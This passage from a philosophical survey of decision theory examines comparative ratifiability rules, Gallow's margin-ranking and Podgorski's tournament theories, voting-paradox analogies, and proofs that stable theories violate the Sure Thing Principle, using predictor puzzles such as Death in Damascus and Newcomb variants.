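Jack Spencer raised a more basic objection in 2023, arguing that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that it is always rational to knowingly choose one's best option. The conflict arises in self-reinforcing decisions. Suppose a predictor who is practically never wrong has filled two boxes, and the agent may take one of them.

| | He predicted A | He predicted B |
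|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $1 | $0 |
| Take box B | $0 | $10 |

If we ignore the tiny chance of an error, A beats B by 1 if she chooses A, and B beats A by 10 if she chooses B. The comparative rule therefore requires her to take B. But suppose she has firmly decided on A and knows that she will take it. She can work out that the predictor predicted A, so there is a dollar in box A and nothing in box B. The rule still forbids A, even though she knows it is her best option.

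The same thing can happen without an almost infallible predictor. Sobel's moviegoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, but his going to the lobby would be a near-certain sign that it hasn't. Suppose popcorn is worth 10, the walk has a disutility of 1, and his choice is a 99% reliable sign either way. Going has an improvement of 8.9 and staying 0.9. Under the rule, he should go to the lobby, even though he currently thinks, with good reason, that the trip would be a waste of time.

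Defenders of the rule can't deny that it forbids A to someone who is sure she will take A, since this is the stability they wanted. They would also find it hard to deny that she can know what is in the boxes. (She couldn't know where the cake was, because going to Aleppo makes it only 60% likely that the cake is there.) So they have to reject the platitude, or at least limit it.

They can limit it by asking where her knowledge comes from. Until she decides, she knows only that whichever box she takes will almost certainly be the better one, and that favors neither. She learns that A is better only by deciding on A, which the rule prohibits. Gallow's complaint about CDT's prohibitions applies here too, since a prohibition would have no force if violating it were enough to cancel it.

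The rule takes account of knowledge that doesn't depend on her choice. If a completely reliable friend looks inside and tells her that the dollar is in box A, she will believe this whichever box she takes. A then has an improvement of 1 and B has an improvement of −1, so the rule recommends A. The objection therefore depends on treating what she infers from her own decision in the same way as what her friend tells her. These seem different, because if she learned that she was taking B after all, she would give up the inference but still believe her friend.

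Still, the objection is awkward for Wedgwood. He holds that the objectively right option is the one that is best in the actual state, and that an agent needs probabilities because she doesn't know which state that is, but someone who has settled on A does know. Yet when Wedgwood argues against the regret benchmark, he uses a case with this structure and finds it obvious that there is a reason to favor the option that would win by more. Although that is obvious before the agent decides, it is much less obvious once she has decided and knows that box B is empty.

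*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes a condition from Spencer and Wells's 2019 paper that helps show where the disagreement lies. An agent has *stable access* to a quantity if she is in a position to know of some option that it maximizes the quantity, and would still be in that position given that she chooses it. An undecided agent doesn't have stable access to the actual contents of the boxes, because she can't tell which box holds more. She does have stable access to the improvements, which is a reason to let them guide her. Once she settles on A, she also has stable access to the contents, and the money in the boxes is what she cared about in the first place.

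We can keep both the platitude and a stable theory. A rule that counted only shortfalls would permit both boxes whatever the agent expected to do, because neither falls short. But it would also permit an undecided person to take the box that will bring her $1 instead of the one that will bring her $10. A better response may be to criticize her decision to take A without criticizing her for carrying it out. She decided badly, but it would be strange to tell her that she should now take a box she knows to be empty.

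### When the better world offers less to improve

That response assumes that, before she decided, B was the better choice. This is plausible when B brings $10 and A brings $1, but the rule ignores these totals. If we add $100 to both boxes in the state where the predictor forecast A, box A holds $101 and box B $100 in that state, and the other state is unchanged. The improvements are still 1 and 10, so the rule still requires her to take B. Yet she expects $101 if she takes A and only $10 if she takes B, and whichever she chose, she would think she had taken the better box.

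Gallow accepts advice of this kind. In a comment on Schwarz's post about decisions without equilibria, he discusses a traveler who can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. A god has predicted her choice. Aleppo and Damascus are equally good for her, so we can compare just Aleppo and Homs. If the god predicted Aleppo, Aleppo is worth −1 and Homs −10. If he predicted Homs, Aleppo is worth −30 and Homs −20. Gallow says she should go to Homs, even though she would expect −20 if she went there and −1 if she went to Aleppo. Going to Homs would make things 10 better than they would have been in Aleppo, whereas going to Aleppo would make things only 9 better than they would have been in Homs.

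This is consistent with his view of Newcomb's problem, where he also tells the agent to ignore how good the world already is. But the advice about Homs shows a weakness in his distinction. How much good an act can do depends partly on the state, which the traveler can't affect. Going to Homs doesn't put her in a position to make things 10 better, but only gives her evidence that she was already in that position. So some of the news that Gallow counts as being about the act is also about what the world has provided. If she ignored this news too, she would be left with the plain probabilities of CDT and its instability. The rule's stability therefore depends on a kind of news that a strict causal theorist has no reason to want.

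### Expecting to regret a choice

In a self-frustrating decision, both improvements are negative. Either every choice in such a case is irrational, or a rational agent may choose an option she expects to regret, as Joyce accepts. Wedgwood says that Death in Damascus may be a paradox in which no choice is rational, though he is sure the button case isn't. But even in the original Death in Damascus, his own rule permits the traveler to go to either city, because the two cities get the same score and the rule permits any option that scores at least as high as the alternative.

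With two options, the comparative rule recommends an option the agent expects to regret only if she would also expect to regret the other. If one improvement is negative and the other is zero or more, the rule selects the option she would not expect to regret. This guarantee does not hold when there are three or more options.

A traveler who has gone to Aleppo can regret where she is without regretting how she decided. She wishes she were in Damascus, because she thinks Death is probably in Aleppo. But if she had decided on Damascus, she would have thought it even more likely that Death was waiting for her there.

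## Extending the comparison to three or more options

The comparative rule compares two options at a time by how much better or worse each would be than the other, on the supposition that the agent chooses it. With three options, she can apply it to each pair, but the results may not form a ranking. In an example from Gallow, she can take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. A predictor put $50 in R if he forecast that she would take P, $150 in P if he forecast Q, and $100 in Q if he forecast R. In each case he left the other two boxes empty. He is 80% reliable, and his errors divide evenly between the other two forecasts.

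If she learns that she will take P, she thinks there is an 80% chance that he forecast P and a 10% chance that he forecast each of the others. P is then worth 0.1 × 150 = 15, Q is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, and R is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40. The other two columns work the same way.

| Value of | given that she takes P | given that she takes Q | given that she takes R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 120 | 15 |
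| Q | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| R | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The *margin* of A over B is the improvement of A over B minus the improvement of B over A. Under the rule, she should prefer A to B when this margin is positive. The margin is 5 − (−110) = 115 for P over Q, 5 − (−75) = 80 for Q over R, and −10 − (−25) = 15 for R over P. So she should prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

Barnett keeps the pairwise comparisons when there are more than two options and recognizes that they can form a cycle like this one. Gallow thinks such preferences are irrational and is inclined to think nobody can have them. Someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R is disposed to trade R for Q and then Q for P. That amounts to trading R for P, so she can't also be firmly disposed to trade P for R.

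In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel distinguishes two senses of "preference". Pairwise preferences are what someone would choose if only two options were available, and they can be cyclical even in a rational person. Preferences in the ordinary sense compare how much she actually values things, and these cannot be cyclical. The cycle among the boxes therefore need not be a contradiction, but she can't use it to decide which box to take when all three are available.

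### Averages that depend on the number of roads

With two options, the rule is equivalent to adding up each row of the table, so one could extend it by adding up the rows of a larger table. This has the fault seen earlier with the five roads to Aleppo, where the number of roads changed the advice. Abelard Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022), shows that adding an absurd option can also change the advice. In his version of Death in Damascus, the agent's friends live in Aleppo, so dying there is less bad. Given that she goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 100 and Damascus 1,000. Given that she goes to Damascus, Aleppo is worth 1,100 and Damascus 0. The rows add up to 1,200 for Aleppo and 1,000 for Damascus.

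Suppose she can also go to Babylon, where Death's brother will torture and kill her. That outcome is worth −500 wherever Death is. If Death predicts that she will go to Babylon, he leaves her to his brother and goes to Aleppo, so the new column adds 100 to Aleppo's row and 1,000 to Damascus's. This raises Aleppo's total from 1,200 to 1,300 and Damascus's from 1,000 to 2,000. Apparently, she should now go to Damascus instead of Aleppo because she has a third option that would be irrational to choose.

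Wedgwood's theory avoids this mistake because it scores each option using only the beliefs the agent would have if she chose it. But he needs a benchmark for larger menus, and he uses the average value of all the available options in each state, as *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* also reports. This benchmark therefore depends on how many options there are of each kind.

Suppose there are n equally good roads to Damascus in the uneven Death in Damascus, and one road to Aleppo. If Death is in Aleppo, the n roads to Damascus are worth 10 each and Aleppo is worth 0, so the benchmark is 10n/(n + 1). If he is in Damascus, the benchmark is 10/(n + 1). The scores are

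Aleppo: 0.6 × (0 − 10n/(n + 1)) + 0.4 × (10 − 10/(n + 1)) = −2n/(n + 1)

Each road to Damascus: 0.1 × (10 − 10n/(n + 1)) + 0.9 × (0 − 10/(n + 1)) = −8/(n + 1)

| Roads to Damascus | Score of Aleppo | Score of each road to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −2.67 |
| 4 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| 5 | −1.67 | −1.33 |
| 9 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

When there are more than four roads to Damascus, the theory recommends going there, even though the extra roads don't make the city any safer. Someone who chooses Aleppo expects Death to be there, so the more safe roads there are to Damascus, the further Aleppo falls below the average option. Someone who chooses Damascus expects Death there instead, so every road to Damascus looks deadly and her own looks only slightly worse than average.

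Wedgwood recognizes that irrelevant options can distort the benchmark. According to Podgorski, he leaves out options that "do not deserve to be taken seriously", particularly dominated ones, before calculating the average. But this would not exclude any of the five roads to Damascus. Each is better than Aleppo if Death is in Aleppo, and exactly as good as the other Damascus roads in either state, so nothing dominates it. If four of them charged a one-cent toll, the free road would dominate those four and they would be excluded, leaving one road to Damascus and one to Aleppo. On Wedgwood's theory, the traveler should then go to Aleppo. It is hard to believe that a toll she could avoid should decide which city she goes to.

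Wedgwood could add that exact duplicates count as a single option. That would deal with the five roads as described, but not with roads that are each slightly better than the others in one state and slightly worse in another, since these are neither duplicates nor dominated.

Excluding dominated options also makes the advice change abruptly when an option's value changes slightly. Suppose that Death's relatives will be in Babylon, that going there is worth −1 whatever Death predicted, and that Aleppo and Damascus are also worth −1 if he predicted Babylon. Their values in the other states are as before. Aleppo then falls short of its average benchmark by about 266 and Damascus by about 366, while Babylon meets its benchmark exactly. The plain average therefore recommends Babylon, although it is never better than the alternatives and usually far worse. Excluding dominated options removes Babylon,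 provided the exclusion covers options that are merely never better, since Babylon equals the other cities in one state. But Briggs (2010) pointed out in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* that an option can escape the exclusion by being only *nearly* dominated. If Babylon is better by a tiny fraction of a point in the state where Death predicted it, it is no longer excluded, and the average recommends it by a wide margin.

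Bassett accepts that benchmark theory selects intuitively rational acts in several cases, but his critique includes a two-option case in which he considers it too strict. In Podgorski's version, a predictor who forecast A put $10,000 in box A and left box B empty. If he forecast B, he put $1,000 in box B and paid $1 million into the agent's bank account yesterday. Whichever box she takes, she expects it to hold more than the other, by $10,000 if she takes A and $1,000 if she takes B. The comparative rule requires A and EDT requires B, but Bassett thinks both choices are rational. Podgorski replies that no other theory on offer gives this verdict, since CDT makes the answer depend on what she expects to do. He adds that a defender of the comparative rule could permit both options whenever both are ratifiable, which amounts to counting only shortfalls.

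### Gallow's ranked list

Gallow keeps the pairwise comparisons, but he lets the larger margins override the smaller ones. His procedure runs as follows.

1. Work out the margin for each pair of options. If A has a positive margin over B, write down "A over B". If the margin is zero, write down a tie.
2. Put the entries in order, with the largest margin at the top.
3. Go down the list and strike out any entry that would complete a circle with the entries kept above it.
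4. Join up what remains. If A is over B, and B is over C or tied with it, then A is over C.
5. If some entries have equal margins, repeat the procedure for the different orders in which they could stand. An option is permissible if it comes out on top at least once.

For the three boxes, the list is P over Q (115), Q over R (80), and R over P (15). The last entry would complete a cycle, so the agent removes it and takes P. If every prize were $100, all three margins would be 70, and she would remove whichever entry she had put last. Each box ranks first under some order, so she may take any of them.

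The procedure has the same form as a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987, with margins in place of majorities, and it shares some of that method's good properties. For example, an option with a positive margin over every alternative always wins. No entry on the list places anything above such an option, so it can't be part of a circle, and the procedure never strikes out any of its entries.

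CDT lacks this property. In Gallow's version of the Frustrater, the predictor is 80% reliable, and he puts $40 instead of $50 in each box if he predicted that the agent would take the $40 envelope. Suppose she starts out evenly undecided between her options. If her only options are the envelope and one box, either box would be worth 28 to her, so CDT recommends the envelope. If all three options are available, each box is worth about 46.7, so CDT recommends either box over the envelope. Gallow's theory gives the envelope a margin of 24 over each box, so she takes it.

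Gallow's theory can favor Ahmed's coin for a similar reason. If Death is right 99% of the time, someone who tosses the coin expects to be worse off by the fee, f, than if she had gone straight to a city, while someone who goes straight to a city expects to be 4.9 − f worse off than if she had tossed. The coin's margin over each city is therefore 4.9 − 2f, so Gallow's agent buys it for any fee below 2.45. An agent who follows EDT would pay almost twice as much.

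Gallow also proves that duplicate options make no difference. He counts two options as duplicates if they have the same value in every state and provide the same evidence about which state holds. A second road to Damascus has the same margin against Aleppo as the first, so the agent keeps or strikes out the entries for both roads together. Aleppo has a margin of 6 over each road, however many there are, so she goes to Aleppo. The proof requires that when she orders entries with equal margins, she favor some options over others consistently throughout the list, though she can choose which to favor arbitrarily.

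The theory does not favor ratifiable options as such. Gallow takes an example from Skyrms in which a perfect predictor has hidden money under three shells. There is $1 under the first, whatever he forecast. If he forecast the first, there is nothing under the others. If he forecast the second or the third, he put $9 under that shell and $10 under the other of the two. Only the first shell is ratifiable, but it has a margin of −7 against each of the others, so the agent should take the second or the third and get $9. This seems right, and cases of this sort were a problem for ratifiability. The theory gives a less definite verdict for the traveler who can stay at home for a payoff of 2. Going to Aleppo is better by 2 if she supposes that she goes, and staying is better by 2 if she supposes that she stays. The margin is therefore zero, and she may do either, although she expects 4 if she goes.

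### A tournament between options

Podgorski also starts from the pairwise margins, but he keeps only whether each option wins, loses or draws. He compares this to an imaginary sport in which every team has its own kind of playing field. To make a match fair, the teams play one game on each home field and add up the scores. An option's "home field" is the column of the table in which the agent chooses it. The combined score is the margin of one option over the other, so an option wins if its margin is positive and draws if it is zero.

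Once every option has been compared with every other, the permissible ones are those in the *top cycle*, the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. If one option beats all the others, it alone is permissible. Aleppo does this in all of the Babylon cases, and Ahmed's coin does if the fee is small. If three options beat each other in a circle, no smaller group meets the condition, and all three are permissible. So in Gallow's three-box case, the agent may take any box, even though P beats Q by 115 and R beats P by only 15.

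Podgorski uses the top cycle because its properties are enough to rule out the worst of the Babylon results. Adding an impermissible option never changes which of the others are permissible. If one option dominates another, the theory never requires the dominated option, and it permits that option only if the dominating one is permissible too. Podgorski doesn't claim that the top cycle is the best way to select winners. The theory of tournaments contains several stricter rules, and every plausible one selects its winners from within the top cycle.

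Hare and Hedden described a case in which that last possibility occurs. A perfectly reliable demon has filled three crates according to his forecast.

| | He forecast A | He forecast B | He forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take crate A | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate B | $1,001 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate C | $0 | $1 | $0 |

This three-crate case has been used against causal decision theory (CDT). A causal agent who knows herself well will choose only a ratifiable option, and only C is ratifiable, though it is certain to bring her nothing. In Podgorski's tournament, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, so she may take any crate. Adding C makes A permissible, whereas A would be impermissible if only A and B were available, because B is never worse than A and sometimes better.

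Podgorski admits that this is a drawback but thinks it is tolerable in a puzzling case. Someone comparing the crates two at a time will find a reason to prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and may reasonably conclude that she might as well take any of them. This argument is more persuasive for A than for C, because A brings her $1,000 and loses to B by a dollar, while C brings her nothing and loses to A by $1,000. The tournament does not take into account the sizes of these defeats, so it treats A and C alike.

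### Future selves as voters

Gallow and Podgorski borrow from voting theory, as Briggs did before them. Briggs treats the agent's possible future selves as voters. The self who has chosen A ranks the options using the beliefs she has after choosing it, so her ballot is the table's column for choosing A. A decision theory has to combine these ballots into a single ranking. Voting theory shows that no voting rule can have every property we want, and Briggs argues that the same is true of decision rules.

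The result, as Podgorski restates it, concerns two conditions. The first is a form of unanimity: if A is worth at least as much as B in every column, and more in at least one, then A should rank above B. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will find this attractive. The second is that the ranking of A against B should depend only on the columns for A and B. As the trouble with Babylon and the row totals suggested, what the agent would believe if she chose a third option does not affect which of the two is better.

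The three crates are enough to show that the conditions conflict. Since the demon is never wrong, the payoffs are also the conditional values. B is worth more than A in column A and the same elsewhere, so by unanimity B ranks above A. Only column A favors B over C, and that column doesn't count in this comparison. If it contained only zeros, unanimity would rank C above B, so C must rank above B here too. The comparison of A with C likewise leaves out column B, the only one that favors C, so A ranks above C. The conditions therefore require B above A, A above C, and C above B, which is impossible in any ranking.

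Some voting paradoxes disappear when voters report how strongly they favor each option. In a LessWrong thread on the paper *'Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes'*, one commenter asked whether this difficulty would too, and another replied that it wouldn't. The crates example confirms the reply, since both conditions already allow a rule to use the exact values in the columns, and the argument works for differences of any size.

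So every theory that ranks the options must violate at least one of the conditions. EDT and the average benchmark satisfy the second condition, because they evaluate each option using only its own column, but they violate unanimity. CDT satisfies unanimity as long as the agent gives every option some probability, but it violates the second condition because it averages over all the columns, including those for third options.

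Podgorski proves a related result about a stronger condition, that the ranking of A against B may depend only on four values: EV(A | A), EV(B | A), EV(A | B) and EV(B | B). If we add an option C whose four values with A are all equal, nothing distinguishes A from C, so they tie and must compare with B in the same way. But EV(C | B) and EV(B | C) can be anything, whatever EV(A | B) and EV(B | A) are, so none of these values can affect the ranking. That leaves only EV(A | A) and EV(B | B), and EDT is the only reasonable theory that compares options by those alone. Podgorski's own theory avoids this result because it doesn't rank the options overall. New options can change the set of winners but not his pairwise results.

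Briggs thinks the conflict seldom matters in practice, because the metatickle defense holds in most decisions. When it holds, all the columns are the same, so the agent's future selves agree and any plausible rule will follow them. This argument depends on Eells and Jeffrey's claim about self-knowledge.

### When a dominated option wins

Gallow's theory sometimes recommends an option that is worse than another in every state. His example, from Spencer and Wells, is the Semi-Frustrater. The agent points to a black or a white box and gets what is in it. A predictor has put $100 in the box he thought she would not point to and left the other empty. He is always right if she points with her left hand. If she uses her right hand, he is right only half the time, but she pays a small fee, here $1.

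| Value of pointing | given left hand to black | given left hand to white | given right hand to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left hand to black | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Left hand to white | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Right hand to black | −1 | 99 | 49 |
| Right hand to white | 99 | −1 | 49 |

Pointing to a given box with the left hand is always $1 better than pointing to it with the right. But most people would use the right hand and expect $49, whereas the left would get them nothing. The right hand also wins on Gallow's list. Pointing right-handed to black has a margin of 98 over pointing left-handed to white, and the same holds with the colors exchanged. The dominance entries, which rank the left hand over the right for the same box, have margins of only 2. These four entries form a cycle. The agent keeps both large entries and strikes out one of the small ones, depending on how she orders them. Either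 way, a right-handed option ranks first.

Podgorski's theory can't give this verdict. All four options belong to the top cycle, so it permits the agent to point with her left hand and get nothing. A stricter tournament rule wouldn't help. Each option beats one other, loses to one and draws with one, and all four occupy equivalent positions in the pattern of results. A rule that uses only wins, losses and draws therefore can't distinguish the right hand from the left. Podgorski notes that his approach would face a problem if two cases shared the same pattern of results but called for different answers. The same problem arises here between two options in a single case.

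Gallow's use of the margins has its own drawback, which appears when we add a third option to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is never wrong. The agent can take only the opaque box, both original boxes, or a third box instead. The third box holds $5,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take both original boxes, and is otherwise empty. This example is not Gallow's and is meant to test his procedure.

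| | He forecast one box | He forecast both | He forecast the third box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the third box | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |

One-boxing has a margin of 1,000,000 over the third box, the third box has a margin of 3,000 over taking both, and taking both has a margin of 2,000 over one-boxing. The last comparison would complete a cycle, so the agent discards it and takes one box. Without the third box, the same theory recommends taking both. Adding an option that the theory forbids therefore reverses its recommendation, and it now requires one-boxing, which pays $1,000 less than taking both in every state.

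| Condition | Average benchmark, nothing excluded | Gallow | Podgorski, with the top cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duplicate makes no difference to the other options | Broken | Met | Met |
| An option that beats each of the others in pairs wins overall | Broken | Met | Met |
| Adding an impermissible option doesn't change what else is permissible | Broken | Broken | Met |
| The theory never requires the agent to choose a dominated option | Broken | Broken | Met |
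| The theory never permits a dominated option | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| The theory ranks all the options | Met | Met | Broken |

Gallow defends recommending dominated options. On his theory, dominance is always a reason to prefer one option to another, and usually a decisive one. Inside a circle, though, there is a reason of this kind against every option, and Gallow writes that "everyone's sin is no one's sin". Someone who points with her right hand is certain that her left would have got her a dollar more, and someone who points with her left hand is certain that the other box contained $100. Gallow compares this to an offer from God of as many days in heaven as one cares to name. Every number is worse than some larger number, yet it seems that one may name a number.

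The comparison isn't exact. In the heavenly offer, every option is dominated, so the agent can't use dominance to choose among them. With the two hands, nothing dominates pointing with the left. The objection to pointing with the left is that the agent would expect the other box to hold the money if she did so, and a strict causal theorist doesn't accept that this objection is as strong as dominance. The theorist can rule out the right hand first and then choose between the boxes. This will cost her $49, a loss she will regard as she regards the poverty of two-boxers.

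Most people will agree with Gallow about the hands. But his defense applies equally to Newcomb's problem with the third box, where every option is also worse than some alternative on the supposition that the agent chooses it. The objection to taking both boxes is that the third would then have been $4,000 better, which is a reason to take the third box, not to take one box and forgo $1,000. Podgorski's theory still permits her to take both, but it also permits her to take the third box, which she knows will be empty if she does.

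## Stability against the Sure Thing Principle

The conflicts Briggs and Podgorski found arise only with three or more options. Gallow has since proved that, on modest assumptions, stable theories violate a principle that is hard to deny and that CDT satisfies, even when there are only two options.

The principle goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, and Gallow states a causal version of it. His example is a bet that the world will end tonight. If the world ends, no money changes hands, so in that case taking the bet is exactly as rational as refusing it. Someone considering the bet can therefore ignore this possibility and ask what she should do if the world survives. In general, let E be something that the agent's choice doesn't influence.

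According to the *Sure Thing Principle*, if A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false, then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E is true.

A weaker version applies only when A and B would lead to exactly the same outcome if E is false, as with the bet.

### What the proof assumes

Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, without the probabilities of the acts themselves. The ranking must be transitive and cover every pair of options, but it may include ties. EDT is stable in this sense. So is a theory that counts an option as rational if some deliberational equilibrium gives it a positive probability, because these values and conditional probabilities determine the equilibria.

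Gallow then makes two assumptions about any plausible stable theory. The first, *risk neutrality*, concerns agents who neither seek nor avoid risk. Such an agent values a 50% chance of $100 exactly as she values $50, so a theory's recommendations for her should treat expected amounts like known amounts. Gallow illustrates this with a second version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor never errs and the payoffs are the conditional values from the original version. A stable theory should make the same recommendations for a risk-neutral agent in both versions. Its recommendations for her can therefore depend only on the table of conditional values.

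The second assumption is that an option is irrational if every alternative *uniformly* dominates it. B uniformly dominates A if some number is higher than every payoff A could bring and lower than every payoff B could bring. Taking both boxes doesn't uniformly dominate taking one, because taking one could bring $1,000,000 and taking both could bring as little as $1,000. So one-boxers can accept this assumption too.

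### The storm and the postponed appointment

Gallow's abstract proof applies to a variation on Death in Damascus. Death always correctly predicts which city the agent will choose, and survival is worth 10. There may be a storm, which would kill everyone in Damascus and keep Death away from Aleppo. If there is no storm, Death waits in the city he predicted.

| | Storm | No storm, he forecast Aleppo | No storm, he forecast Damascus |
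|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The probability of a storm is δ, whichever city she chooses.

| Probability of | given that she goes to Aleppo | given that she goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | δ | δ |
| No storm, he forecast Aleppo | 1 − δ | 0 |
| No storm, he forecast Damascus | 0 | 1 − δ |

If δ is 0.2, multiplying the two tables gives these conditional values:

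| Value of | given that she goes to Aleppo | given that she goes to Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Going to Aleppo | 2 | 10 |
| Going to Damascus | 8 | 0 |

If there is a storm, Aleppo uniformly dominates Damascus. If there is no storm, each city is worth 0 to someone who goes there and 10 to someone who goes to the other. Exchanging the names of the cities leaves these values unchanged, so a stable theory must rank the cities equally in this case. By the Sure Thing Principle, Aleppo therefore ranks above Damascus overall.

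But the principle also leads to the opposite conclusion. Subtracting 2 from both entries in the Aleppo column and multiplying the results by 10/6 changes the entries to 0 and 10, which makes the table symmetric again. Gallow shows that even the weak principle permits adding any constant to the entries in any column and multiplying them by any positive number.

We can see why by replacing the storm with the possibility that Death has already postponed the appointment, in which case either city is worth 5. The probability of postponement is 40% given that she goes to Aleppo and zero given that she goes to Damascus. If she goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2 and Damascus 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. If she goes to Damascus, Aleppo is still worth 10 and Damascus 0. These conditional values are the same as in the storm case, but here the weak principle allows her to ignore the possibility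 of postponement, because postponement would make both cities equally good. Without that possibility, the cities are symmetric and must tie.

The conditional values are the same in both cases, so a stable theory must give a risk-neutral agent the same advice in both. But the Sure Thing Principle requires the theory to rank Aleppo higher in one case and to rank the cities equally in the other. The contradiction arises for any δ between zero and one half when the probability of postponement is 2δ.

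CDT avoids violating the principle because it uses the act probabilities. If the agent is evenly undecided, CDT values Aleppo at 6 and Damascus at 4 in both cases. In the storm case, the principle requires CDT to rank Aleppo higher, because the cities are worth the same if there is no storm. In the other case, supposing that Death hasn't postponed lowers the probability that she is going to Aleppo from 50% to 37.5%. On that supposition, Aleppo is worth 6.25 and Damascus 3.75. Since the cities don't tie, the principle allows CDT to rank Aleppo higher.

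The comparative rule favors Aleppo in both cases, because Aleppo falls short by 6 and Damascus by 10. This is strange in the postponement case, because only the chance of a postponement puts Aleppo ahead, and a postponement would make her choice irrelevant. The equilibrium theory goes wrong in the storm case instead. It permits both cities and so ranks them equally, although the storm gives her a reason to prefer Aleppo and nothing else distinguishes them. Gallow adds that the deliberational theories of Skyrms and Joyce also violate the principle, even though they aren't stable in his sense.

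### Three Doors

Gallow's second result requires only the weak principle, but it relies on a stronger assumption about options that every alternative uniformly dominates. The agent should be able to choose among the remaining options as though such an option had never been on the menu.

CDT violates this assumption, as Gallow shows with a case he calls Three Doors. The agent must choose door P, Q or X, and a predictor who is never wrong has forecast her choice.

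| | He forecast P | He forecast Q | He forecast X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose P | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Choose Q | $0 | $0 | $101 |
| Choose X | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

If she thinks the probability that she will choose X is above 100/101, or about 99%, CDT recommends Q. Once she chooses Q, she knows that there is nothing behind it, and CDT recommends P. If X weren't available, CDT would have recommended P from the start.

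A simple argument supports choosing P. Both P and Q are certain to turn out better than X, so she shouldn't choose X. If she doesn't, there is $100 behind P and nothing behind Q, so she should choose P. Gallow says he isn't offering the case as an objection to CDT, but he thinks verdicts like this lead people to look for a stable theory.

A causal theorist who requires full deliberation can agree about P. The agent sees that X is hopeless, becomes less confident that she will choose it, and ends up certain that she will choose P. But on Armendt's account, an agent who has to stop deliberating while she still expects to choose X should choose Q.

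The second proof starts with three boxes, A, B and C, one of which holds $60.

| Probability that the $60 is in | given that she takes A | given that she takes B | given that she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Box B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Box C | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A leaves the decision unchanged, so a stable theory must rank all three boxes equally. If the money is in C, A and B are both empty. By the weak principle, A and B must also tie on the supposition that the money isn't in C. The conditional values are then as follows.

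| Value of | given that she takes A | given that she takes B | given that she takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 24 | 20 | 45 |
| Box B | 36 | 40 | 15 |
| Box C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Box C is now hopeless. If she removes it, she can no longer take it, so its column goes too. A is then worth 24 or 20, and B is worth 36 or 40. B uniformly dominates A, so they can't tie.

### Keeping the principle or keeping stability

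Defenders of CDT can keep the Sure Thing Principle if they accept decision dependence, meaning that the theory's advice changes with the agent's expectations. Some of them don't mind this. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* even relies on it to answer an objection by Ahmed and Adam Elga about deterministic laws.

Stable theorists have to give up the principle. Buchak faces a related problem, because her theory of risk violates Savage's original version. Briggs objected that people who follow her theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions, and Buchak concedes that it has some disadvantages. Her agents violate the principle because they are cautious, but Gallow's result covers agents who aren't cautious at all, so stable theorists need a different justification.

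She might narrow the principle instead of dropping it. Both proofs use a state that the agent's choice is evidence about, such as the postponement or the money's being in box C, so neither works if the principle applies only when the choice neither influences E nor is evidence about it. EDT satisfies this narrower principle, and so does the comparative rule for two options. But one-boxers also reject the dominance argument because the choice is evidence about the state. Anyone who takes both boxes because she can't influence the forecast must explain why lack of influence is enough for dominance but not for the Sure Thing Principle. Perhaps she can say that dominance depends only on which option is better in each state, while a possible postponement also affects how much is at stake. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up some of the causal theorist's original idea.

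Rejecting risk neutrality looks less promising. A theory could ignore every state in which both options lead to the same outcome and apply the comparative rule to the rest. That gives the right answers about the storm and the postponement. But if a postponed appointment were slightly better in Damascus, the theory could no longer ignore that state, and the improvement to Damascus would break the tie in favor of Aleppo.

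### Leaving some options unranked

The proofs also require a theory to rank every pair of options. Without this requirement, a theory could leave the cities unranked, rather than tied, despite the symmetry between them. The Sure Thing Principle would then not apply to the storm case, because the principle starts from two equally rational options.

Gallow replies in a note that anyone who believes in such gaps can take "at least as rational as" to mean "not less rational than", which he says restores a complete, transitive ranking. But the resulting ranking isn't always transitive. Suppose that neither city ranks above the other, and that a free meal in Aleppo wouldn't change this. Then Aleppo is not less rational than Damascus, and Damascus is not less rational than Aleppo with a meal, but Aleppo *is* less rational than Aleppo with a meal. So leaving options unranked does block the proof.

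In *Indecisive Decision Theory*, Weatherson defends gaps of this kind when there are two ratifiable options. He argues that no theory can systematically choose between them without violating basic principles of dynamic coherence. He concludes that both are permissible, but that neither is best and they don't tie.

Causal theorists disagree about these decisions. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, identifies four views among people who all take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The views differ on the choice between boxes A and B, which hold $101 and $100 respectively if the predictor forecast A, and nothing and $10 if he forecast B. Arntzenius and Gustafsson follow EDT in such cases and take A. Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski and Barnett apply the comparative rule and take B. Spencer and Fusco permit either, and Joyce makes the answer depend on what the agent initially expects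 to do.

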